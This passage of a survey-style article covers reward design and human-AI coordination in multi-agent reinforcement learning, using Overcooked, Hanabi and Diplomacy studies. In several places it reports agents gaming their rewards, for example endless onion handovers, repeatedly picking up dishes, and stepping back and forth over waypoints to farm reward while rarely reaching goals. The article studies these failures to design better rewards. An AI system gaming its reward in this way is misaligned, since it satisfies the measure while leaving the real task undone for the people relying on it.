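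Behavior Shaping rewards each cook for its own events and both cooks for deliveries. Designers can also reward only the whole team, or reward each agent only for its own part of the work. *Learning Symbolic Task Decompositions for Multi-Agent Teams* (Shah, Lauffer and colleagues, 2025) uses an example of three repair robots to show what can go wrong in each case. Any two of the robots must first meet at headquarters, and then the team must visit a red station and a yellow one.

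Suppose a team of three robots receives a single reward when the job is done. If two robots do all the work while the third stands still, all three receive the same reward, and the learning algorithm reinforces the third robot's idleness along with the others' work. Helping can still be the better policy for the third robot, because the team may finish sooner and so earn a less discounted reward. But as with any shared reward, each robot is slow to learn which of its own actions helped.

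Now suppose each robot receives a reward only for its own station. The two stations are in a hazardous area that holds one robot at a time. Once a robot has visited the yellow station, it has earned all the reward it can, so it has no reason to leave, and it keeps the other robot from reaching the red station. An individual bonus can also make an agent do too much, as in the two-cook example, where cook A came to prefer carrying onions to passing them.

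OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in 2019, had a setting called team spirit for mixing the two kinds of reward. If $r_i$ is an agent's own reward and $\bar r$ is the average over the team, the agent learns from

$$(1-\tau)\,r_i+\tau\,\bar r,$$

where $\tau$ is the team spirit. OpenAI raised $\tau$ towards 1 during training. Early on, each agent got clear feedback about its own play, and later it had to care equally about everyone's results. In a two-player kitchen with a 3-point onion bonus, $\tau=0.5$ would give 2.25 points to the cook who potted the onion and 0.75 to the other. A small amount of sharing can be enough: in the two-cook example, cook A prefers passing again once $\tau$ exceeds about 0.22.

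Each agent in DeepMind's Capture the Flag population had its own reward weights for events such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. The designers didn't fix these weights by hand. An evolutionary process replaced the weights of agents that often lost with altered copies of the weights of agents that often won.

Shah and colleagues also combine individual and team rewards, and let the algorithm search for a division of labour. They write the task as a list of events with rules about their order. A program generates ten ways to split this list into a shorter one for each agent, favouring splits in which the agents' lists are short and about equally long. In each training episode, the algorithm picks one split, favouring those on which the agents have recently done well but still trying the others. Each agent earns a reward for completing its own list and a small additional one when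 the team completes the whole task.

In Overcooked, one possible split gives all three onions to one cook and the dish and delivery to the other. The second cook can then fetch a dish and wait by the pot, so waiting becomes part of a job that earns a reward. Shah and colleagues tested their method in five environments, two of them Overcooked layouts. It learned better than agents that all received the whole task, which did worst in all five. The result favours individual rewards, but these also arrived earlier, since an agent can finish its own subgoals before the team finishes the task.

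Each agent could also observe how far the team had progressed on the whole task. When Shah and colleagues removed this information, the robots largely failed the repair task, and two cooks in a cramped corridor learned more slowly and less reliably. To get out of its partner's way, an agent apparently needs to know what the partner still has to do. The test kept the small team reward, so it doesn't measure how much that reward contributes.

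### When is a dish worth picking up?

Changing which event earns a reward can matter as much as changing the reward's weight. Picking up a dish helps only if a soup will soon need one. If every pickup earned 3 points, a cook that put a dish down and picked it up again every two timesteps would earn 600 points in a 400-timestep game, as much as 30 deliveries. Rewarding pickups only while a soup is cooking helps, but the cook could still earn 30 points during the 20 timesteps of cooking, which is more than it would earn for delivering the soup.

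The rule needs several conditions to close the loophole. It could reward a cook for taking a dish only if the dish comes from the dispenser, more soups are on the way than there are dishes in the cooks' hands, and no dish is lying on a counter. A cook that puts a dish down then gets no reward for picking it up again or for taking another one.

Such conditions also affect who does what. Under this rule, a cook gets no bonus for laying out several dishes in advance, though some people might consider that sensible preparation. In Forced Coordination, only the cook on the supply side can reach the dispenser, so only that cook can earn the bonus.

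Another solution is to stop rewarding the event. *Beyond Partner Diversity* gives 3 points for potting an onion, 5 for taking out a cooked soup, and none for picking up a dish. The agent still has a reason to fetch a dish, because it needs one to take out the soup and earn the 5 points.

### Rewarding a handover or its effect

A handover is harder to define, because the same movement can be helpful or pointless. *Beyond Partner Diversity* defines it as one agent putting an item down and another picking it up shortly afterwards. The researchers compared a bonus for this event with a reward for influencing a teammate, which doesn't name any particular event. They trained teams of three cooks on two layouts, with 12 runs for each combination. The table shows the average score and standard deviation across runs.

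| Layout | No added reward | Handover bonus | Influence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 105.1 ± 16.8 | 48.0 ± 47.7 | 155.5 ± 48.4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 176.7 ± 26.9 | 107.7 ± 80.5 | 195.6 ± 23.5 |

These scores appear to include the points for onions and soups, which would make each delivered soup worth 34 points. The handover bonus reduced production proportionally most in Pipeline, the layout where handovers are most useful because the cooks do best by passing items along a line. Production there fell from about three soups to between one and two. The standard deviation is as large as the average because only some teams got stuck in endless handovers.

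The influence reward works in several steps. First, the method finds the action that would change the kitchen most, judging by where the cooks and objects are and who is holding what. It then checks whether a teammate takes that action within the next four timesteps. Two neural networks learn to predict this. One uses only the current state of the kitchen, and the other also uses what the first cook has just done. With a single teammate, the first cook's reward is

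$$\max\big(q(\text{follow-up}\mid o,a)-p(\text{follow-up}\mid o),\;0\big),$$

where $o$ is the state of the kitchen as the cooks observe it, $a$ is the first cook's action, $p$ is the prediction without that action and $q$ is the prediction with it. With several teammates, the method averages over them.

Suppose a cook puts an onion on the counter, and knowing this raises the predicted chance of a follow-up from 30% to 45%. The cook earns 0.15, which the method multiplies by 5. If the onion lands where nobody can use it, the chance doesn't rise and the cook earns nothing.

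The formula also stops rewarding endless handovers. Once two cooks pass an onion back and forth in a fixed pattern, the state of the kitchen is enough to predict what both will do next. Knowing the first cook's action then adds nothing to the prediction, so $q$ equals $p$ and the reward disappears. Useful handovers stop earning the reward for the same reason once they become routine, but by then they lead to deliveries.

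The small size of the influence reward also provides some protection. Even after multiplication by 5, it is typically a few thousandths of a point per timestep, or one or two points per game. A team would lose far more by giving up a soup than it could gain from the influence reward.

The window for the follow-up has to match the pace of the game. In Pipeline, lengthening it from one timestep to four raised the average score by 31.7%, because a teammate often has to walk before it can respond. Lengthening it to seven lowered the score by 32.1%. Over seven timesteps, a teammate is more likely to make the follow-up anyway, so the reward is less closely tied to the action that triggered it.

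The researchers also tested the influence reward on 14 combinations of layout and team size by adding it to MAPPO, a multi-agent form of PPO in which the agents train with a shared estimate of how well the team is doing. The average score rose in all 14, but often only slightly. The gains were small on the two-player versions of Cramped Room and Coordination Ring. On the three-player versions, plain self-play scored higher than MAPPO with the influence reward (262 against 214 in Coordination Ring). The influence reward seems worth adding mainly where the cooks depend on handovers.

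The full method uses the influence reward to train a set of teams, then trains an agent to steer its partners towards the patterns of the better teams. Thirty people played with this agent, ten alone and twenty in pairs. It was compared with two agents trained by other methods, on three layouts. With one person, it scored significantly higher than both in Pipeline, with 251 points against 217 and 174. With two people, it scored significantly higher than both in Forced Coordination, with 479 against 435 and 423. With either number of people, it did not score significantly higher than both on any other layout. People trusted all the agents less than their human teammates. Since the full method has other new parts, these results are only indirect evidence that rewarding influence makes an agent better with people.

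### Asking a language model to write the rewards

All these rules depend on a designer who anticipates how agents will exploit them. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) had a language model design the rewards instead. The model receives descriptions of the task and the simulator's data, then writes four short programs that calculate a subgoal reward for each agent at each timestep. An automatic check rejects programs that crash, behave randomly or produce unlimited rewards, and the model gets a few chances to repair them.

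The researchers then train new agents with each valid program, adding its reward to the task reward. They rank the programs by task reward alone, so a program can't rank higher just by giving larger rewards. The language model receives the results and writes four more programs. The search ends after this second round.

The table shows average deliveries per 200-timestep episode for agents trained on the task reward alone and for agents trained with the best program from each round.

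| Layout | Task reward alone | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 7.40 | 9.00 | 9.40 |
| Forced Coordination | 1.60 | 2.75 | 5.15 |
| Coordination Ring | 0.15 | 5.10 | 7.65 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 11.55 | 16.10 | 19.05 |

The improvement is largest in Coordination Ring, although the baseline there is uncertain. Urgun and Gungor report that the baseline agents averaged 0.15 deliveries, which at 20 points each would give a task reward of 3, but they also report an average task reward of 13. Either way, the agents trained on the task reward alone rarely delivered a soup.

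The comparison doesn't show that a language model writes better rewards than a person, because the baseline had no subgoal rewards, and the usual points for onions and dishes would probably have helped too. Some of the improvement may also be luck, since the winning program was the best of several and the reported variation is between test episodes, not repeated training runs.

Urgun and Gungor also calculated three measures of cooperation, which they gave to the language model as feedback but didn't use for ranking. The first, payoff imbalance, compares how many subgoal points each agent collects. For two agents with totals $S_1$ and $S_2$, it is essentially

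$$\frac{|S_1-S_2|}{|S_1|+|S_2|}.$$

The imbalance between the two cooks' rewards fell considerably in Forced Coordination, which suggests that the later programs rewarded both the cook supplying the ingredients and the cook at the pot. This would fix the weakness that Behavior Shaping had on that layout. But the imbalance is calculated from points rather than work done, so if a program gives both cooks the same points for every onion, the imbalance is zero even when one of them pots all the onions.

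The second measure, incentive alignment, is the correlation between the two agents' subgoal rewards over time. It rose on the three other layouts. It has the same limitation, because any program that always gives both agents the same reward scores the maximum of 1.

Action coupling, the third measure, concerns behaviour. It is the mutual information between the agents' actions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

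$$\frac{I(A_1;A_2)}{\sqrt{H(A_1)H(A_2)}}.$$

Here $H$ measures how varied an agent's actions are, and $I$ measures how much one agent's action reveals about the other's. The result is 0 if the actions are unrelated and 1 if each action determines the other. Coupling rose on all four layouts, and Urgun and Gungor take this as a sign of better coordination.

Higher coupling could be good or bad for agents that will work with people. Two cooks' actions are coupled if they adjust to each other, but also if they follow a fixed routine without paying attention to each other. If the routine has them always move at the same moments, each cook's action reveals a lot about the other's. Such a routine is a convention, and it fails with a person who doesn't know it.

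### Learning the reward from rankings

Abboud and Gal (2026), in *ARMS*, replace the written reward program with a neural network. While the agents train, the method stores short segments of their play and compares them in pairs. The network learns to assign rewards so that the segment with more task reward also gets the higher total. If $G(x)$ is the total that the network gives to segment $x$, the training assumes that segment $x$ ranks above segment $y$ with probability

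$$\frac{e^{G(x)}}{e^{G(x)}+e^{G(y)}},$$

and adjusts the network until these probabilities match the actual rankings. The agents then train on the new reward, produce new segments, and the cycle repeats.

Abboud and Gal prove that a learned reward can replace the original without changing the Nash equilibria, provided that it ranks every possible course of play in the same order for every agent. Unlike potential-based shaping, this condition doesn't require the rewards to cancel out. But the proof assumes a deterministic environment, which matters when a partner is unpredictable.

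Suppose a cook can earn 40 points for certain by working alone, or can pass onions and earn either 120 or 0 with equal probability, depending on what its partner does. Passing is better on average, at 60 points. Raising the reward for working alone to 100 would make that the better choice, without changing the order of the three outcomes. Changing reward values can therefore change how willing an agent is to rely on its partner, even when the ranking stays the same.

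The trained network also approximates the ranking only roughly. It learns from 16-timestep segments and calculates each agent's reward from that agent's own observation and action. The theorem motivates the method but doesn't guarantee anything about the resulting agents.

Abboud and Gal tested ARMS with teams of 8, 16 and 32 agents that had to find their way through a grid without blocking each other. Each agent earned 0.01 points for each waypoint it reached on the route to its goal, but the researchers made this reward sparse by delivering it only every 20 timesteps. With 16 agents and independent PPO, the total reward collected during training was 2,156 points with ARMS, 1,307 with potential-based shaping and 1,213 with no shaping.

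Yet the agents rarely reached their goals. A team of 16 reached about 0.5 goals per 256-timestep episode. The agents had learned to step back and forth over a waypoint to keep collecting its reward. ARMS learned to reproduce this flaw in the waypoint reward because it used that reward to rank the segments. When the researchers greatly increased random exploration, the team of 16 reached about 8 goals per episode, and a team of 32 went from about 3 to 30. On new maps, agents trained this way also collided less than those trained without ARMS, averaging 1.96 collisions per timestep instead of 2.88 for teams of 16.

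### Does task return predict a good partner?

Ranking rewards by the number of soups delivered guards against this kind of failure, because an agent can't deliver a soup without making one. It also rules out reward programs that leave both cooks idle or passing onions back and forth. Those agents would be useless to a human partner too, so it is reasonable to require a minimum task return.

The ranking is also weak evidence of how well the agents would work with people, because Urgun and Gungor score each program by how well two agents perform after training together. Two programs would tie if they differed only in whether the agents circle Coordination Ring clockwise or anticlockwise, even if people strongly preferred one direction. A program that produces a fast, rigid pair would beat one that produces slightly slower agents who make room for an unfamiliar partner. The search improved deliveries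 the most on Coordination Ring, where ordinary self-play agents lose most of their score with partners from other training runs.

In *Controllable Complementarity*, participants rated the agent higher with each additional delivery they made together. But they often chose settings that gave each partner a clear role over settings that scored as well or better. A search that counts only deliveries made by trained agents playing together would not favor such settings.

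A search could instead rank rewards by how well the agents do with partners they haven't trained with. The training of the Capture the Flag agents came closer to this, because each agent played with changing teammates from the population and had to work well with all of them to win. But those teammates had learned by the same method, and such a ranking is useful for human partners only to the extent that the test partners behave like people.

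## Why do agents that cooperate well with each other fail with people?

Self-play programs have beaten the best people at chess and Go, but that success doesn't guarantee that a self-play cook will be even a decent partner for an average person. Carroll and colleagues explain why with two small games in which the agent chooses left or right, and then the person does.

The first game is zero-sum, so every point the agent gains is a point the person loses. The agent goes right, expecting the person to make the best reply and limit the agent to 3 points. If the person makes a mistake, the agent gets 7. In the second game, both players receive the same payoff. The agent goes left because both can then get 8 points. If the person makes a mistake, both get 1 point, the worst possible outcome.

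The general rule follows from the definition of a Nash equilibrium $(\pi_1^*,\pi_2^*)$. Let $J$ be the agent's expected return. In a zero-sum game the opponent's return is $-J$, and the opponent can't gain by changing policy alone, so

$$J(\pi_1^*,\pi_2)\ge J(\pi_1^*,\pi_2^*)\quad\text{for every }\pi_2.$$

With a common payoff, the partner's return is $J$ itself, and the inequality is reversed:

$$J(\pi_1^*,\pi_2)\le J(\pi_1^*,\pi_2^*)\quad\text{for every }\pi_2.$$

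An agent can expect at most its equilibrium score with any partner, whereas that score is the minimum it can expect against any opponent. Trained networks only approximate an equilibrium, so this limit is approximate in practice. From one starting position in Asymmetric Advantages, an agent paired with a human proxy outscored two agents playing together.

Suppose the agent in the second game could also go right for a guaranteed 5 points. If the person errs with probability $p$, going left earns $8-7p$ points on average, which is more than 5 only if $p$ is below 3/7, or about 43%. An agent that has trained only with a competent copy of itself has never encountered the mistake, so it goes left however often people err.

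### The Overcooked experiment

Carroll and colleagues tested this idea with the two clones of human play described earlier. They used one as a training partner and the other as the human proxy, which they paired with each agent in tests. They chose a slightly stronger clone as the proxy because people usually outperform their clones.

| Agent | Partner in training or planning | Result with the human proxy |
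|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Copies of itself | Far below its score with itself, and often no better than the training clone |
| Population | Three agents that learn together | Much the same as self-play |
| Joint planner | A partner who follows the best joint plan | Far below its score with itself |
| Training clone | None, as it only imitates people | Usually between self-play and the clone-trained agent |
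| Clone-trained agent | The training clone | Better than self-play and the population |
| Gold standard | The proxy itself | Better still, but below self-play agents with each other |

The gold standard agent, which trained with the proxy, still scores lower with it than two self-play agents score together, because the proxy is slower and less accurate than a trained agent. That part of the loss is due to the partner. The rest, the difference between the gold standard's score and the self-play agent's score with the same proxy, is due to the self-play agent's inability to work with this partner.

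On most layouts, agents trained with the clone from the start never learned to play properly and let the clone collect the reward alone. Carroll and colleagues therefore began with self-play and gradually replaced the agent's copy with the clone. They didn't need to do this in Forced Coordination, because neither cook can earn anything alone there.

Sixty people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk played all five layouts, each with one of three agents: self-play, population or clone-trained. The clone-trained agent scored higher than both others on three layouts and about as high as the better of them on the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant. In Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, it also did better with people than people did with each other. Training with a clone helped less in Forced Coordination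 and Counter Circuit, where the clones were poor models of people.

The effect was weaker than in the simulations, probably because people adapt. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent always carried soup right and then down, even when the person blocked that route and the other was free. People noticed this and moved out of the way, which the proxy couldn't learn to do. The simulations and the user study also aren't fully comparable, because the researchers improved their training settings after the user study and reran only the simulations.

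Perhaps the clone-trained agent did better only because the clone acts more randomly than a self-play partner and so leads the agent into more varied situations. Carroll and colleagues consider this unlikely, since the population agents also failed and the planner, which can plan from any situation, did badly too. A population of three similar agents offers little variety, though, and they concede that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the loss.

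In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only the top pot but people used both, so the agent often waited at the top pot while the person filled the bottom one. The person may be following a different convention, may have overlooked a better plan, or may like using the bottom pot. Each explanation has separate evidence behind it and calls for a different fix.

### Conventions that people can't read

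The clearest example of an arbitrary convention comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game with five colours and ranks from 1 to 5. Players see their partner's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a token to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or rank. The team builds a pile for each colour in ascending order and scores a point per card, up to 25. Three wrong plays end the game.

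*Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes agents that averaged 24.2 points with each other. When one agent gave the hint "red" or "yellow", its partner responded by playing its newest card in over 80% of cases. The hint literally identifies which cards are red or yellow, but these agents used it to mean that the newest card was playable. All the highest-scoring agents in the study used two colours in this way. A person who took a "red" hint literally would look at the red cards and not play the newest card.

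The rules don't favour red and yellow. Hu and colleagues point out that swapping the colours throughout the game changes nothing else, so another training run may use other colours for the same message. They trained 12 self-play agents with different random seeds and network designs. The agents averaged 23.97 points when paired with themselves and 2.52 when paired with each other. In one case, an agent used a hint of the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

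Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with a self-play agent and one with an other-play agent, which had trained with partners whose colours were randomly relabelled. The players averaged 9.15 points with the self-play agent and 15.75 with the other-play agent. They lost all three lives in 85% of games with the self-play agent and 45% of games with the other-play agent. The same self-play agent had averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in random seed, so even agents whose training runs lead to similar conventions can be hard for people to understand. Other-play isn't a complete solution. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) uses an other-play agent as its example of an agent that does well with other agents but gets poor ratings from people.

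People bring conventions of their own. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measure how far Hanabi players go beyond the literal content of hints. Before each play, they calculate the probability $\hat p$ that the card will fail, using only what the hints literally say and which cards the player can see. If $y$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, the convention gap is

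$$\operatorname{mean}(\hat p)-\operatorname{mean}(y).$$

Suppose hints have narrowed a card to red or blue and to ranks 2 to 5. Eight unseen cards fit this description and three of them are playable, so the chance that playing the card fails is $\hat p=5/8$. If players fail only 40% of the time in such positions, the gap is 22.5 percentage points. Such a gap means that the partner's choice of hint depends on more than the hint's literal content. It can arise without an agreed code, for example when a considerate partner tends to hint at playable cards.

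Pairs of people had a gap of 26.2 points. Fukushima and colleagues also analysed older games between people and three rule-based agents, two of which choose hints by reasoning about what they want the person to do. Based on literal information alone, the cards people played were about equally likely to fail with each agent, at 38% to 41%. But the actual failure rate was 34.4% with the agent that doesn't reason this way, and as low as 14.4% with the other two. Two participants made over half of the human plays, but the difference also appeared when the researchers compared the same person's results with different agents.

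Even strong agents may not use the hints that people use. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, compare people with agents trained in five levels. Agents at the first level take hints literally, and those at each later level can read more into them. The top-level agents averaged 24.16 points, against 18.52 for games between people. Conventions differed most for hints that point to one card but are about another. When people played a card after a colour hint about a different card, their gap was 61.3 points, compared with 13.7 for the top-level agents. The people came from an online community that teaches its own system of conventions, so casual players probably rely on such hints less.

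### Self-play in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Only one player can win outright, but players usually need temporary allies. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they have to infer each other's plans from their moves. When one unit supports another's attack, the two orders must match exactly. Two allies may have several equally good ways to attack, but they gain nothing if they pick different ones.

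Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play without human data. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, which is zero-sum and leaves no room for allies, DORA beat top human players, averaging 78% of the points after a statistical correction for luck. For the seven-player game, the researchers placed one agent among six copies of another. An agent as good as its opponents would average 14.3% of the points.

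| Single agent | Six other players | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot, built from human games | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA does poorly among agents that play like people, and those agents do even worse among copies of DORA, so neither is simply the stronger player. The last two rows resemble the Hanabi results because two runs of the same method learned incompatible ways of playing.

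Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, then tested DORA with people. In a tournament with 62 human participants, each game had one agent and six people. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd of the 43 players who completed at least five games. An agent called Diplodocus-High averaged 27% and ranked first. It too learned by self-play, but with a penalty for straying from human play:

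$$u_i(\pi)-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i).$$

Here $u_i$ is the player's usual expected reward, $\tau_i$ is a policy that imitates people, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the agent's policy $\pi_i$ is from $\tau_i$, and $\lambda$ scales the penalty.

Without a penalty for departing from human play, self-play can cause an agent to lose conventions that work with people, even if it starts with them. A version of DORA whose networks were first trained to imitate people became worse at predicting human moves during self-play. In a mixed group of agents, it scored 15%, compared with 13% for DORA and 28% for Diplodocus-High.

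### Expecting a partner to play perfectly

An agent can also fail with people even if it has learned no convention of its own. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a layout in which a person stands near a finished soup and the dishes, while the agent faces a pot that still needs an onion. The pair would do best if the person added the onion and the agent served the soup, but the person goes for a dish. An agent that expects the person to follow the best joint plan assumes they will turn round and fetch the onion, so it goes for a dish too, and both try to serve the same soup.

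The joint planner in their experiment makes this kind of error. It doesn't learn, but at every timestep it calculates a nearly optimal plan for both cooks, takes its own next action, observes its partner's action, and plans again. It therefore reacts to surprises, but always assumes that its partner will follow the plan from then on. The researchers observed that much of its loss with the proxy seemed to come from planning for perfect movement, when human play is much slower.

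A planner given the proxy's exact policy scored considerably better. A planner given the training clone's policy instead often got stuck in a loop with the proxy for the rest of the game. Both always chose their most likely or best action, so neither would do anything to break the loop. These tests covered only two layouts, with scores estimated from 100 timesteps of play. The tests show that expecting perfect play can cause failure on its own, but not how much it contributes to the failures of self-play agents.

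An agent can also expect too little of people. The Diplomacy tournament included an agent trained to be the best response to a clone of human play. It scored 23% on average, while the two versions of Diplodocus scored 27% and 26%. Bakhtin and colleagues think the agent relied too much on blunders that clones make and people usually don't. The tournament was too small to confirm the difference, but the gap was larger in the mixed group of agents, where the agent scored 18% and the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%.

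### Partners who want something else

A person may play skilfully, understand the agent's convention and still refuse to follow it because they care about something other than the number of soups. In effect, this partner has their own event weights, while the agent expects a partner who cares only about the task reward. Practice would help two cooks who started with different conventions, but it won't help much if they want different outcomes.

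In the Overcooked user study, Carroll and colleagues found many games in which participants mostly watched the agent or got in its way. They suspected that these people, who knew they were playing with an AI, were testing where it would fail. The researchers excluded 41 games from the main analysis, either for this behavior or for technical reasons. With these games included, the clone-trained agent's advantage over self-play narrowly missed statistical significance ($p=0.06$).

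This is weak evidence about ordinary partners, because being curious about an experiment is different from having a preference about how to cook. *Controllable Complementarity* offers better evidence, since many of its participants chose clear roles over settings that scored as well or better. Artificial partners with known event weights, such as a cook that favours onions over tomatoes, allow a more controlled test.

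### How far are subgoal rewards to blame?

Private conventions also arise without subgoal rewards. Hu and colleagues found that separately trained self-play agents entirely failed to coordinate in the ten-lever game, which has no intermediate events to reward. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) reports 30 self-play runs on a tiny version of Hanabi in which a player has to signal which hand it holds. Some runs learned one code and some another, and players with different codes misunderstood each other. In full Hanabi, the agents in the 2018 study received a point for each correctly played card, as in the game's own scoring. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) also found that training runs with similar scores can learn very different conventions.

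Agents can fail with people even when they were trained or planned without subgoal rewards. The planner in Overcooked had none, since it planned for deliveries. Bakhtin and colleagues state that they used no reward shaping for the two-player version of DORA. They trained the seven-player version with the same method and describe it as learning from scratch with no human data.

Subgoal rewards may still make the problem worse, since event weights can change an agent's role, as the two-cook example and Behavior Shaping showed. But a bonus for onions is the same whether a cook walks round Coordination Ring clockwise or anticlockwise. Subgoal rewards therefore probably influence who does which job more than they influence choices between equivalent options, like the direction of travel or the colour of a hint.

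Separating the two causes would take an experiment with several reward schemes and many training runs for each. One scheme would use the task reward alone, and the others would add different subgoal rewards. The researchers would keep agents with similar self-play scores, so that differences in skill don't distort the comparison, and then pair them with people. Let $H$ be an agent's average score with people and $w$ its reward scheme. The variation in $H$ between agents splits into two parts:

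$$\operatorname{Var}(H)=\operatorname{Var}_w\big(\mathbb E[H\mid w]\big)+\mathbb E_w\big[\operatorname{Var}(H\mid w)\big].$$

Agents' conventions can vary between reward schemes and between training runs with the same scheme. If conventions are mostly accidents of self-play, the variation between runs should be much larger. Cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs, would be an easier check. If the reward weights determine the convention, agents trained with the same weights should work together better than agents trained with different ones.

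The experiment would be hard to run in Coordination Ring, where conventions matter a good deal but agents barely learn from the delivery reward alone. Researchers could start some training episodes with a soup already cooked, which makes that reward easier to reach without adding another reward, though this might also affect which convention the agents learn. The study's size is another obstacle. Four schemes with 20 runs each would produce 80 agents, and testing each agent with five people would take 400 sessions.

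Subgoal rewards influenced every learning agent in the Overcooked study by Carroll and colleagues and many of the training partners in the one by Wang and colleagues, so neither study can separate the two causes. Other researchers may have run the full experiment.

### What about the teams that did well?

Teams of people and agents have performed well in Dota 2 and Capture the Flag, even though the agents trained without people. Carroll and colleagues argue that this success may come from the agents' individual ability rather than from coordination. An agent that aims and reacts much better than a person can win fights on its own, which helps its human teammates even if they never coordinate with it.

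A team score alone can favour the agent that coordinates less well with a person. Suppose one agent makes seven soups alone and eight with a person, while another makes three alone and seven with a person who would also make three alone. The first team makes more soups, but only one more than its agent makes alone. The second team makes one more than its two cooks would make separately. A test of coordination therefore also has to measure what each player can do alone, or how much each player's actions depend on the other's. Forced Coordination avoids the problem because neither cook can make a soup alone.

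OpenAI Five's victory over the Dota 2 world champions is weaker evidence still, because its teammates in that match were copies of itself. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that the copies share all their information, which makes the match equivalent to a two-player zero-sum game. In such games, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum score. That guarantee doesn't explain why mixed teams did well. Individual skill is a plausible explanation, but this evidence doesn't test it.

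Good human players also struggle with strangers. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two Hanabi agents built with human data scored higher than human experts did when paired with unfamiliar people of varying skill. The experts had a clear lead only when their partners were also experts. Many advanced players mostly play with people they know and discuss their strategies after games, so they too depend on conventions that a stranger may not share.

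## Can training with partners that have different rewards repair this?

An agent that practises with a single partner learns that partner's habits, so the usual remedy is to let it practise with many. The recipe has two stages. First, the designer trains a partner pool, a set of policies that stand in for the people the agent may meet later, and freezes them. Then a new agent plays with partners drawn at random from the pool $\Pi$ and learns the policy with the highest average score:

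$$\pi_A=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\frac{1}{|\Pi|}\sum_{\pi_k\in\Pi}J(\pi,\pi_k).$$

This policy is a best response to the pool as a whole. The partners no longer learn, so the agent has to adapt to them. It can usually remember the current episode, so if some partners circle Coordination Ring clockwise and others anticlockwise, it can watch which way its current partner goes and follow.

### Fictitious Co-Play

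In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) built the partner pool for their method, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), from 32 self-play agents that differed only in their random seed. They kept three versions of each agent: untrained, at about half its final score, and fully trained. The different seeds supply different conventions, and the unfinished versions supply less skilled partners.

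The unfinished versions mattered a great deal. With a human proxy, the FCP agent averaged 10.6 deliveries in a 540-timestep game, while an agent that trained only with the 32 finished partners averaged 4.7. An agent that trained with all three versions of only four seeds averaged 8.4, so 12 partners of mixed skill prepared it better than 32 finished ones did. Part of the gain may come from self-reliance, because an agent whose partner moves at random has to learn to make soup alone.

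In the user study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games over the five layouts. They delivered significantly more soups with the FCP agent than with a self-play agent, an agent from a population that learned together, or an agent trained with a clone of human play ($p<0.001$ for each). They also preferred it to all three, although the preference over the clone-trained agent was barely significant ($p=0.047$). The agents shared a learning algorithm and network and differed only in their training partners. The clone wasn't a strong training partner, though, because it had learned from only half of the five recorded games per layout.

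In kitchens with two pots, the FCP agent used both almost equally, as people did. The other agents mostly used one, as Carroll and colleagues' self-play agent had.

All the partners in this pool learned from the same reward, which gives 20 points for a delivery and 1 for putting a tomato in the pot. They differ in how they pursue that reward and how well they do so. Strouse and colleagues warn that their method may produce poor partners if the reward doesn't match the way people approach the task.

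### An onion in the tomato soup

Yu and colleagues built a kitchen layout, Distant Tomato, in which this happens. A soup of three onions or three tomatoes earns 20 points, and a mixed soup earns nothing. The tomato soup cooks in half the time, but the tomatoes are so far away that onion soup is the better choice overall.

With FCP on this layout, every agent in the pool learned to cook only onion soup. The final agent therefore had almost no experience of a partner who cooks tomatoes. When a person put tomatoes in the pot, the agent added onions, and the soup was worthless. Adding agents trained from more seeds would probably not help, because they would also learn that onions earn more reward.

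A person may simply like tomatoes or dislike onions. To cover such people, the training pool needs partners who are good at pursuing their own preferences but score poorly on the designer's reward.

### The hidden-utility game

Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), the method that Yu and colleagues propose, trains such partners by giving the two players different rewards. The agent's policy $\pi_a$ maximises the task reward $R_t$. The partner's policy $\pi_w$ maximises a hidden reward $R_w$, which the agent can't see. Writing $J(\cdot,\cdot\mid R)$ for the expected return under reward $R$, an equilibrium of this game is a pair of policies with

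$$J(\pi_a^*,\pi_w^*\mid R_t)\ge J(\pi_a,\pi_w^*\mid R_t)\;\;\text{for all }\pi_a,\qquad J(\pi_a^*,\pi_w^*\mid R_w)\ge J(\pi_a^*,\pi_w\mid R_w)\;\;\text{for all }\pi_w.$$

Their main lemma says that for any fixed policy a person might follow, some hidden reward has an equilibrium in which the partner plays exactly that policy. The proof has three steps:

1. Take the person's policy $\pi_w$ and let $\pi_a$ be a best response to it under the task reward.
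2. Hold $\pi_a$ fixed, which leaves the partner with a single-agent problem.
3. Choose $R_w$ so that $\pi_w$ is the solution to that problem.

For the last step, the proof adds a bonus for varied behaviour, $\alpha$ times the entropy of the partner's choice in each state. Many hidden rewards then work, and the simplest is

$$R_w(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi_w(a\mid s).$$

With this reward, a partner who follows some policy $\pi$ has an expected total of

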